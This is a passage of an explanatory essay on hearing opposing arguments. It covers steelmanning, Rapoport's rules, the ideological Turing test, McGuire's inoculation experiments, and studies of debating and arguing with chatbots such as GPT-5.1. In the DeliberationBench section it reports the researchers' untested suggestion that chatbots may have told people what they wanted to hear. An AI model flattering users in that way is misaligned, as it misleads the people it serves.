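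A large dose seems to help for teaching people facts or changing their view of a politician. Dose size doesn't explain why affective polarisation fell after Levy's light intervention but not after a month of CNN. But Levy had an enormous sample and could detect effects that others would miss. Casas and colleagues had 505 people in one group and 279 in the other at the end. The standard error of a simple difference between groups of that size is √(1/505 + 1/279), or 0.075 standard deviations. A study can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.21, or seven times the effect Levy found. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes a study more sensitive, but probably not seven times more.

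Most of these experiments measured opinions and feelings rather than accuracy, although Guess and his colleagues tested knowledge of events and some of Broockman and Kalla's questions had right answers. The results from Türkiye are a reason not to assume that people who move towards the other side have become better informed. The pro-government outlets there reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations among people with weaker party loyalties.

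These experiments all used typical opposing content. Participants in the CNN experiment watched the usual evening programmes, Bail and colleagues chose posts at random, and Casas's participants picked from what the sites had published. No one gave participants the strongest case against their views, or the best replies to it. Bail's result is therefore only weak evidence that seeking out strong opposing arguments would backfire, and the CNN experiment's success is only weak evidence that it would work.

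The CNN experiment suggests that people looking for the best case against their view should also check the other side's outlets for news that their own outlets have not reported. Much of what the Fox viewers learned was news that their own network had barely reported, and even an excellent argument may leave out such facts if its author assumes that everyone knows them.

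## Steelmanning: what it asks for and the dispute over its use

Participants in the news experiments didn't have to look for the best case against their views. In *On Liberty* (1859), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who haven't looked for that case have no grounds for their opinions, even if those opinions are true.

Mill argued that in geometry all the argument is on one side, so a student who understands the proof of a theorem knows the grounds for it, but in politics, morals and religion the truth depends on weighing two sets of conflicting reasons. He estimated that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour a rival opinion. Someone who has never met the rival's reasons is therefore missing most of their own case. As Mill put it, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."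 He thought such a person should suspend judgement.

Mill also cared where the opposing arguments came from. He thought people should hear them in their most persuasive form, from those who believed them and did their utmost to defend them. Hearing them from one's own teachers, along with the teachers' refutations, was not enough. As a fallback, when no such opponents existed, he thought people should imagine them and supply the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent.

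Hardly anyone has time to seek out the strongest objections to all their opinions. Mill considered the suggestion that ordinary people could leave objections to experts and trust that someone had answered them. He replied that the experts would still need to hear the objections in their most difficult form, and that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. That is a good argument for open debate, but it doesn't show that everyone must take part. A person can reasonably trust astronomers about the distance to the sun without studying rival estimates, as long as the astronomers have to answer their critics.

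### Charity and Rapoport's rules

The principle of charity is to interpret what someone says in the most reasonable way, which is less than Mill asked for. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in the late 1950s, in discussing how a listener can work out whom a speaker is talking about. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, liked a certain Latin construction and was married to Boadicea. The last statement fits a different man, but a listener should assume that Charles means Julius Caesar, because that makes four of the five statements true. Charity in this sense helps the listener understand whom Charles means, but does not involve correcting his mistake about the marriage.

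Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, proposed rules for debate in 1960. He wanted each side to state the other's position to the other's satisfaction, identify the circumstances in which it would be right, and look for ways in which the two sides were alike. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned these ideas into four steps for critics:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way.
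2. List any points of agreement, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then begin to criticise.

Dennett, in *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, recommends this procedure to anyone reviewing a book or responding to a conference talk. In its first step, the other person judges whether the summary is good enough, which is a safeguard that charity lacks. But this step takes a lot of work, and Muehlhauser (2016) writes in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading* that people in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort. He values it when they do, because it saves time for a reader who wants a quick first impression of a debate. Rapoport himself wrote in 1968 that his approach was mostly irrelevant to opposing the Vietnam War, because nobody could hold that kind of conversation with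 a government at war.

### Where the word came from

A straw man is a weak or distorted version of an opponent's argument, which a critic attacks in place of the real one. Steelmanning means responding to the strongest version of the argument instead, even if no opponent has stated it.

The word "steelman" had an earlier, separate use. World Wide Words, a website about the English language, reports that the US Department of Defense was drafting requirements in the mid-1970s for the programming language that became Ada. The first rough draft was the "strawman", and later drafts were the "woodman", "tinman", "ironman" and "steelman", each better able to withstand objections. The drafters were improving their own proposal rather than an opponent's.

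The earliest example of the modern term in Word Spy's *steel man* is a 2003 forum joke that a straw man had become so big and strong that it would soon turn into a steel man. The first proper definition there comes from an October 2011 post by Muehlhauser on LessWrong. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) dates the concept to late 2012 and names an essay on statistics by Jacob Steinhardt as the first mention its author could find. Muehlhauser's post is a year older, though his definition is in a footnote that he could have added later. In December 2012 the blogger Chana Messinger described steelmanning as addressing the best form of someone's argument "even if it's not the one they presented", and many people have since used her wording.

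### A worked example: rent control

People use the word for several different things. Skeptic Ink matches each of them to a way of making a straw man.

| Straw man | Steelman |
|---|---|
| Distort the argument to weaken it | Amend the argument to strengthen it |
| Direct attention to the wrong part | Direct attention to a better part |
| Use or invent a weak version | Use or invent a strong version |

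There is no official procedure, but someone who wanted to do all of this could take these steps:

1. Write down the opponent's conclusion and the reasons they give for it, including any they leave unstated.
2. Look up the best existing defences of the same conclusion.
3. Find the reasons that are false or weak, and see whether the argument can do without them or use better ones.
4. Add the best evidence available, even if nobody on that side has cited it.
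5. Check that the new argument still supports the original conclusion.
6. Try to answer it, and change one's mind if one can't.

Suppose a city is considering a limit on how fast rents can rise, and an economist who opposes it wants to steelman it. The table gives four invented versions of the case for the limit.

| Version | Argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Landlords are greedy. If the city bans high rents, there will be cheap homes for everyone. | A ban on high rents doesn't build any homes. |
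| As people usually make it | Rents are rising faster than wages, and families who have lived here for years are having to leave. The city should limit the increases. | Evidence that the limit makes homes scarcer and raises rents for everyone else. |
| The economist's steelman | Moving is expensive, so landlords can overcharge settled tenants, and nobody sells insurance against that. A limit on increases works as insurance. If it exempts new buildings and lets landlords reset the rent between tenants, they still have a reason to build. | Evidence that a subsidy would insure tenants at a lower cost. |
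| A tenants' organiser | People who have made their lives in a neighbourhood have a right to stay there. The limit must also apply between tenants, because otherwise landlords profit by driving people out. | A reason to think that living somewhere for a long time does not create such a right. |

The steelman is better than the usual argument in some ways. It explains why tenants can't protect themselves by moving, and it addresses the objection that rent control discourages building. But the organiser would reject it because it allows landlords to reset the rent between tenants, which she thinks defeats the purpose, and because it leaves out the right to stay, her main reason for supporting rent control.

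The same evidence also affects the two arguments differently. Diamond, McQuade and Qian reported in 2019 that San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control reduced tenants' moves by 20%, but that affected landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%, which probably raised rents across the city. The economist might conclude that a subsidy would have protected tenants without the loss of housing, so the case for rent control fails. The organiser could reply that money is no substitute for a home. The economist would have refuted the steelman without answering the organiser's argument, and might never learn that the two were different.

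### The ideological Turing test

An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that people who hold it mistake them for a fellow supporter. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on the website Econlib (2011) and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals.

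Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he could pass as a liberal better than Krugman could pass as a libertarian. He would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same with five libertarians and a libertarian audience. Even a perfect impostor should expect about 17% of the votes, because voters who could only guess would pick him one time in six.

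Passing such a test takes knowledge of the other side, but not necessarily fairness. Caplan expected to win partly because economists learn Krugman's views in their training, whereas Krugman would have to study libertarianism in his spare time. The test can also reward mimicry. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian describes trying to argue as a liberal. More readers thought the attempt a failure than a success, which he attributes partly to their knowing he was a libertarian and partly to his using little aggressive rhetoric.

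Caplan also suggested that the test could help show which views are true. He argued that a view is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing. This inference is risky because people choose what to study, and those who master a view may have been inclined to accept it from the start.

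### Should people steelman each other?

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that passing the ideological Turing test is usually a better aim than steelmanning. He wants people to be able to describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, and doesn't care whether they can imitate the opponent's jargon. He also recommends looking for cruxes, the points that would change someone's mind if they turned out differently. In the rent control example, the supply of housing might be a crux for the economist but not for the organiser.

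Bensinger objects to steelmanning mainly because what a person believes is a question of fact, and a listener who replaces the belief with one that seems more plausible gets that fact wrong. Also, if a friend says something false and the listener responds to a similar claim that is true, the friend may never learn of the error. Bensinger thinks "charity" is worse, because people use the word both for being friendly and for describing others accurately, so they may think they have been accurate when they have only been friendly.

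Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky both dislike steelmanning. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote that a steelman is usually weaker than the original argument. He thought the technique was useful when someone has heard only a garbled version of an idea, such as a mystic's account of quantum mechanics, and wants to work out what a competent person might have said. In a respectful conversation, he would offer a steelman only to make his own assumptions clear.

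Zack Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, thinks Bensinger has this backwards. The ideological Turing test measures how well someone understands another person's picture of the world, and Davis is usually more interested in the world itself. He admits that he couldn't pass the test for Islam or extrasensory perception, and he considers this a real gap in his knowledge, but he doesn't have time to fill it. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass a test on his views before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes.

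Davis thinks that steelmanning, by contrast, is something truth-seekers do naturally. If a criticism of his work is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns about the weakness only by repairing the criticism. He compares this to programming, where people often accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own and nobody thinks it strange. He also quotes Steven Kaas, who advised in 2008, before the word "steelmanning" was in use, that people who want to produce truth should fix their opponents' arguments for them.

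The post *in favor of steelmanning* (2023) defends a looser version, in which the "strongest" argument is whichever one seems strongest to the person steelmanning. Its author imagines being sad and not liking dogs much. A friend recommends getting a dog, mostly because dogs are joyful, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. The author finds only the second reason convincing and decides to get a cat. The post compares such a steelman to fan fiction and advises people to tell the other person when they are doing this.

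Getting the cat may have been a good idea, but the author has not tested the original opinion about dogs. The example fails the fifth step of the procedure above because the new argument supports a different conclusion. It also shows why "strongest according to me" is a poor standard for someone worried about confirmation bias. In the death penalty experiments, people judged evidence less sound when it opposed their views. Someone who chooses the version of an opposing argument they find most plausible will tend to choose the one closest to what they already think, as the economist did when turning a claim about rights into one about insurance.

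Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear. One commenter on Davis's post suggests using steelmanning to assess positions and the ideological Turing test to understand people. Someone who wants to persuade the organiser, negotiate with her or report her opinion needs to know what she thinks, and a steelman will mislead them. Someone deciding how to vote on rent control needs the best arguments on each side, whoever thought of them. Davis is right that an argument nobody holds can still be correct. The common complaint that a steelman is often not what anyone believes, which *how to come to better conclusions by playing steelman* also mentions, is therefore a weak objection to using the method in private to check one's own opinions.

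But even a voter who cares only about the policy should usually start by listening to its supporters. The economist can't strengthen the argument about a right to stay without first hearing it. Davis makes a similar concession, that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and that they should then try the ideological Turing test first.

A commenter on *in favor of steelmanning* asks why anyone would invent a stronger argument when they could look one up. Suppose supporters of rent control have published 30 different arguments, and the economist thinks of three new ones. If all 33 were equally likely to be the best, the economist would have a 3/33, or about 9%, chance of having thought of the best one. The real chance is probably lower, since the supporters have had more time and more reason to find good arguments. Inventing arguments makes more sense when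 few capable people have defended a view, which is when Mill recommended it.

Bensinger and Davis argue mainly from their own experience of conversations, and neither offers an experiment. Psychologists have, however, tested what happens when people argue for the other side. Steelmanning probably does more to improve accuracy, while learning to state an opponent's real view probably does more to reduce affective polarisation, since people may find it harder to despise someone whose reasons they understand.

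### Why weak opposing arguments can do harm

Reading only poor arguments against their view may leave someone worse off than reading none, because it can make them harder to persuade with a good argument later. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on inoculation that William McGuire, an American psychologist, began publishing in 1961. McGuire thought that exposure to weakened arguments might protect a belief in the same way that a vaccine containing a weakened germ helps the body resist the real one.

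William McGuire wanted beliefs that people had never had to defend, so he chose truisms about health, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. In a 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, 130 students first received defences of some of these truisms. Each defence either gave arguments for the truism or mentioned arguments against it and refuted them. In a second session, the students read essays attacking the truisms, then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. They also rated truisms that had been attacked but not defended, and others that had been neither attacked nor defended.

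| What came before the rating | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.6 |
| An attack only | 6.6 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 7.4 |
| Opposing arguments with refutations, then an attack | 10.3 |

The attack lowered agreement by 6.0 points among students who had received no defence. Hearing supporting arguments prevented about 13% of that loss, and hearing opposing arguments refuted prevented about 62%. Students who had heard only their own side were almost as easy to persuade as those with no defence, much as Mill would have predicted.

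In another experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire attacked the beliefs with arguments that the defence had not mentioned. The refutations protected the beliefs almost as well, which suggests that the students were not simply remembering the refutations and reusing them. McGuire thought the students had discovered that their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to start defending it. The effect is not confined to truisms. In 2010, Banas and Rains combined the results of later experiments and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who had received no defence (d = 0.43).

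The protection against new arguments is worrying for someone trying to find out what is true. Seeing a weak objection fail is little evidence for a belief and no reason to resist a better objection. Inoculation can protect false beliefs from correction as well as true beliefs from misleading attacks. Another of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. In 1974, a World Health Organization committee recommended abandoning indiscriminate mass X-ray screening. A student inoculated in the experiment might have been slower to accept that advice.

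These experiments don't show that weak arguments are harmful on their own, because the defences that worked came with refutations. But people usually meet the other side's arguments together with refutations, in articles by writers on their own side who quote an opponent's claim to rebut it. Mill warned against this when he said that hearing objections from one's own teachers was not enough.

Steelmanning can have the same effect if the person who builds the argument rebuts it immediately. The argument may be weaker than they think, and they alone judge whether the rebuttal succeeds. It would be safer to read a committed supporter's own case, wait a while before replying, then show the reply to someone who holds the view and ask what it gets wrong.

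## Arguing the other side: student debates and chatbot opponents

Bensinger and Davis disagreed about whether it is worth learning to pass the ideological Turing test, which requires posing convincingly as a supporter of an opposing view. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into a paid game for 203 American students to find out whether trying to pass it would change their opinions or make them feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them.

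Each student had already taken a side on an issue such as abortion, affirmative action or mask rules, and was willing to discuss it. The researchers randomly assigned about half to argue for their own side and the rest to argue for the other. In the debate version, 151 students prepared for 25 minutes and then argued in pairs for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat room. In the writing version, 52 students wrote an essay without talking to anyone.

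The two students in each debate held the same opinion, but one pretended to disagree. Other students then judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. Debaters who convinced most of their judges that they had the better argument and were sincere could double their basic pay of $24, though some students received course credit instead of money.

The table shows how far students moved from their earlier answers, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that opinions moved towards the other side, or that feelings towards opponents became warmer. The follow-up came two to six weeks later.

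| Task | Students | Opinion straight after | Opinion at follow-up | Warmth straight after | Warmth at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | 25 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Debated for the other side | 75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Wrote for their own side | 27 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Debated for their own side | 76 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.51 for the debaters' immediate change of opinion, but that is probably the follow-up figure.

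These are large changes of opinion. Before the experiment, the students' answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a shift of 0.91 standard deviations is roughly 1.3 points. By a rough calculation, the average student started about 1.5 points from neutral, so those who wrote for the other side ended up close to neutral on average.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing works best at first, while debating has a more lasting effect on warmth. The evidence for this contrast is weak. They ran the debates in one year and the essays in another, so they did not randomly assign students to write or debate. Only 13 of the 25 students who wrote for the other side answered the follow-up survey. The difference in warmth between those writers and the students who debated for the other side was not statistically significant at either point.

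The researchers randomly assigned sides, so the soundest comparison is between students who did the same task for different sides. Opinions moved further among those who argued for the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations for writers and 0.42 for debaters. At follow-up, the difference was still 0.78 for writers but had shrunk to 0.22 for debaters and was no longer significant. Writers who argued for the other side also showed more warmth, by 0.55 at first, but this difference later vanished. Among debaters, the difference in warmth was 0.11 at first and 0.21 later, neither of which was significant. The debaters' lasting warmth may therefore have come from debating either side or, since there was no group that did neither task, from something unrelated to the experiment.

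Gamba and colleagues found no reliable sign that students who passed the test, by seeming sincere and persuasive to the judges, changed their opinions more than the others. If anything, those who passed changed slightly less. This gives some reason to doubt that the skill Caplan wanted to measure is what makes people more open-minded. Searching for the opposing arguments may be enough, even if students can't convince the judges that they believe them.

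### Less bias, or a new one?

A student who moves towards the other side may have corrected a one-sided view, or may just have talked themselves into the position they had to argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments, for whom the second explanation is much more likely. The organisers randomly assigned each team to a side, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

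Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that relevant statements were true. In a debate about whether to regret free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters earned more, on average, if they answered honestly and accurately.

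Their answers still leaned towards their assigned side. The two sides had given the same answers on average at the start of the tournament, but after 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart. They were also 6 points apart on how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win in other rooms. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Sides were assigned by a draw, which has no bearing on what British people said in a survey, so the whole 7-point gap is error.

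Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly help. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Debaters counted more arguments for the other side after the debate than before, so they were not ignoring their opponents. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 did not reduce the bias in factual beliefs. More experienced and successful debaters showed less of that bias, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

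Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias came partly from how debaters prepared. The debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and then didn't account for having searched mostly for those. Enke's participants made a similar mistake with the missing numbers.

The same mistake can also make someone's view more balanced. Suppose a question has many equally good arguments on each side, and each argument a person knows multiplies her odds for that side by 1.5. A partisan knows six arguments for her own side and two for the other. Her four extra arguments put her odds at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84% that her side is right. She then prepares a speech for the other side and finds four new arguments for it. With six arguments on each side, her probability falls to 50%, which is where it should be.

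Suppose a newcomer who knows two arguments on each side prepares the same speech. He finds the same four arguments as the partisan, so he now knows two for one side and six for the other. The same work has biased him, lowering his probability for the first side from 50% to 16%.

Gamba's students all started with an opinion, so they were more like the partisan, while Schwardmann's debaters were more like the newcomer. But Gamba's experiment had no right answers, so it can't show that moving towards neutral made the students more accurate. Someone who uses this exercise to check a belief should therefore prepare both sides, and afterwards distrust any new confidence in the side they prepared last.

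### Whose reasons should people imagine?

People can argue for the other side by coming up with their own reasons for its conclusion or by imagining how a supporter would argue. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) compared these approaches in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*. In three experiments with 2,734 people, participants came up with arguments for a position they opposed, on questions such as universal health care. Those who first took the perspective of someone who held that position became less receptive to it and changed their attitudes less than those who only listed arguments.

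The researchers think this happens because people who imagine an opponent produce reasons that fit the opponent's values rather than their own. Someone who opposes universal health care because she values self-reliance might imagine a supporter saying that society owes everyone care, and find this no more convincing than before. If she hadn't been told to imagine an opponent, she might have thought of people who stay in jobs they hate because they would lose their insurance if they started a business, an argument that appeals to her belief in self-reliance. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was weaker when participants imagined an opponent whose general values resembled their own.

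The economist who steelmanned rent control also chose reasons that fitted his own values. His argument misrepresented the tenants' organiser, but it may still do more to change his mind than an accurate account of her views would. *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes the researchers as saying that self-persuasion can shift entrenched views, but that perspective taking can undermine it.

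Gamba's results don't contradict this, although the students had to sound like sincere opponents and still changed their opinions. The experiment had no group that listed arguments without trying to seem sincere, and students in such a group might have changed their opinions more.

Writing from an opponent's point of view may work better when the opponent is a real person who will read the result. In experiments that Tuller and colleagues published in 2015, participants' views on weight discrimination and abortion became less entrenched after they wrote about the issue from the point of view of a partner who disagreed with them. In later experiments, this happened only when they had met the partner in person and expected the partner to read what they wrote. According to Pacific Standard's *One Way to Weaken Political Polarization*, the vast majority of participants started with liberal positions,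 so it is unclear whether conservatives would respond the same way.

Gamba's writers never met an opponent, yet their opinions changed substantially. They did expect judges to look for signs that they were pretending, and most could earn money by avoiding such signs. Perhaps any demanding reader is enough to produce this change, but nobody has directly compared writing for such a reader with facing an opponent.

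### Chatbots as opponents

Willing opponents are hard to find, but a chatbot can play one at any hour. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 American adults argued with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 about a contested issue, such as postal voting or oil drilling, typically for about 16 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to argue for their own side or the other, and the chatbot always argued against the assigned side. Another 58 people wrote an essay for one side instead.

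Zhu and colleagues found that defending their own view against a chatbot reduced people's affective polarisation, or hostility towards opponents, more than arguing against their own view did (d = 0.21). It also moved their opinions further towards the other side (d = 0.20). The researchers had expected people who argued against their own view to become less hostile.

The likely reason is that people who defended their own view had to listen to a fluent chatbot argue against it, while people who argued for the other side heard the same chatbot defend the view they already held. In the essay groups, where nobody argued back, people who wrote for the other side reported understanding its perspective better than those who argued for it against the chatbot (d = 0.53).

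Gamba's debaters also heard an opponent defend their real opinion when they argued against it, and they still moved towards the other side. But that opponent was another student, who may have been easier to resist than GPT-5.1. People also found it hard to argue for the other side. In Zhu's experiment, 17% of those assigned to do so did not, which would have weakened that group's results.

Among participants who had to argue against their own views, affective polarisation fell more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win (d = 0.26). The two styles worked about equally well for people defending their own views. Offering participants £1 for persuading the chatbot or showing it what it had missed did not reduce hostility.

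People who defended their view against a capable chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who only wrote an essay for their own view (d = 0.43), which is encouraging for the three-step method. The essay groups were small, however, and support for democratic norms fell among those who defended their view against the chatbot, compared with those who wrote an essay for it. Many participants had started at the top of the democratic norms scale, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

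### Chatbots as discussion partners

Zhu's chatbot had instructions to disagree, whereas the chatbots in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) simply discussed an issue with participants. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked about travel.

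Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with those of deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Researchers then measure how the participants' opinions have changed.

The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, and the conversations about travel did not. If deliberation makes people better informed, this is indirect evidence that the chatbots informed people too. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, and it did not shrink after the chatbot conversations (it rose by 0.03, which could easily be chance). Average opinion can change while the gap stays the same, for example if Democrats and Republicans each become one point more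 favourable to nuclear power.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas a discussion group contains people who disagree. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Zhu's results, in which hearing the opposing case seemed to be what moved people. However, the polls, unlike the chatbots, also offered briefing material and experts, and they took place several years earlier with different participants. Any of these differences could explain why only the polls brought the parties closer together.

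People may also resist a chatbot if they suspect it of taking sides. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade each person of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party opposing their own. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

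| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| A mild warning of bias against their party | 0.93 |
| A strong warning of bias against their party | 0.86 |

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28% and cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who received the warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. Afterwards, they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

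The real reduction may be larger than 28%. The researchers picked people for their mistaken beliefs, so, as in the death penalty experiments, their views would probably have drifted somewhat towards the middle anyway. If, say, this drift accounted for 0.3 points of the fall in every group, ChatGPT's own effect would be 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with the strong one, a reduction of 38%.

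If the economists' consensus is correct, the warning made people less accurate. It might have protected them if ChatGPT had been arguing for something false, but the experiment did not test that. The warnings did not address whether the particular arguments were sound. As with the news sites that Metzger and colleagues tested, doubts about a source made people less receptive to useful information from it. But most of the persuasive effect remained even after the strong warning.

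### When opponents agree and allies disagree

Democrats generally expect Republicans to oppose higher taxes, so a Republican who argues for them might teach a Democrat something new about Republicans. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether such surprises reduce hostility. Each of their 1,983 American participants described a position on an issue they had picked, then discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it agreed with the participant.

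Party and opinion usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate in studies of real conversations. Using a chatbot let the researchers vary each independently. The table shows how much affective polarisation, in points on a feeling thermometer, differed from its level among people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Difference in affective polarisation | Main reason |
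|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | Cooler towards their own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | Warmer towards the other party |

The last result disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly noticed the chatbot's position. The result may have come partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil. The chatbot from the person's own party that disagreed with them reduced polarisation mostly by making people like their own party less. This narrows the gap between their ratings of the two parties, but few people who worry about political hatred would see it as the improvement they wanted.

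After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, people also thought the other party's views were closer to their own. Their own opinions on the issue did not measurably change in any condition. This approach can therefore reduce affective polarisation without anyone learning a new argument, and it may work because nobody has to face an unwelcome one. However, participants found the surprising conversations less satisfying.

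Conversations between real people show a similar pattern. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that talking with a supporter of another party raised sympathy for that party's supporters by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale (d = 0.43). The increase was smaller when the two people disagreed. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Americans from different parties talked about their idea of a perfect day, and hostility toward the other party fell by about as much as it had risen over two decades.

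A single exercise may not be the best way to improve both accuracy and goodwill. Conversations seem to reduce dislike most when they are about something both people agree on, or about nothing political at all, but someone checking whether a belief is true needs to hear disagreement. Zhu's experiment suggests that a civil argument can still reduce hostility, though it probably won't create as much warmth as a chat about a perfect day.

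### How long the goodwill lasts

The effect of the perfect-day conversations disappeared within three months, which is typical. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments for reducing hostility between American partisans, taken from 25 published studies. The average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it faded within two weeks.

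Gamba's figures can be converted to roughly the same scale, because the students' ratings of the people they liked least had a standard deviation of about 20 points.

| Treatment | Change straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 77 treatments (Holliday and colleagues) | 5.4 points | Faded within two weeks |
| Writing for the other side (Gamba and colleagues) | About 9 points | No clear change after two to six weeks |
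| Debating for the other side (Gamba and colleagues) | About 5 points | About 7 points after two to six weeks |
| Talking to an opponent who agrees (Kim and colleagues) | 5.3 points | No clear change after a month |

Kim and colleagues measured the gap between feelings towards the two parties, while Gamba and colleagues measured warmth towards the less-liked side in a dispute. Even so, arguing for the other side does not seem much more powerful than other treatments. An effect of about 5 points is more than three times the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues achieved with redesigned social media feeds, but the effect of a single conversation soon wears off, while a feed can keep working for as long as people use it.

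The student debates are the only treatment whose effect did not appear to fade. However, the follow-up included just 46 people and found no significant advantage for arguing the other side over arguing one's own, so it is too weak to outweigh the evidence from the other treatments. Zhu's participants also came back after two weeks, and their hostility had risen again, though the comparison is imperfect because the second session asked about opponents on a different issue.

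Holliday and colleagues ran two large experiments to test whether repeating the exercise helps, giving people several treatments in one sitting or repeating them over time as boosters. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting reduction in hostility. They conclude that lasting change will probably depend on how politicians behave and on the incentives that reward conflict.

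Changes of opinion may last longer than changes of feeling. At follow-up, students who had written for the other side had kept most of their shift in opinion but lost their added warmth toward opponents. Only 13 of them answered the follow-up, but the contrast is plausible, because someone who has found a good argument against their view may remember it for a long time, while their feelings about opponents again depend on what opponents say next.

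## The COVID-19 origins debate: following arguments and rebuttals

None of the experiments so far went on long enough to test the last step of the three-step method, which is to follow the replies to their end. A public debate about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or leaked from a laboratory, which ended in early 2024, was long enough to test it.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayesian updating to disputed public questions. Rootclaim concluded that the virus probably leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, with the bet settled by a debate. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted, although the sum was a large part of his savings. He argued that the virus spread from animals to people (zoonosis) at the Huanan Seafood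 Market in Wuhan.

The blogger Scott Alexander described the event in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024). He held the stakes for a $1,000 fee and later bet on a natural origin himself, so he was not a neutral party. The debate had three sessions, on the early spread, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides presented for an hour and a half, then answered questions from each other and the judges for three hours. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin stood in for Wilf in the session on genes.

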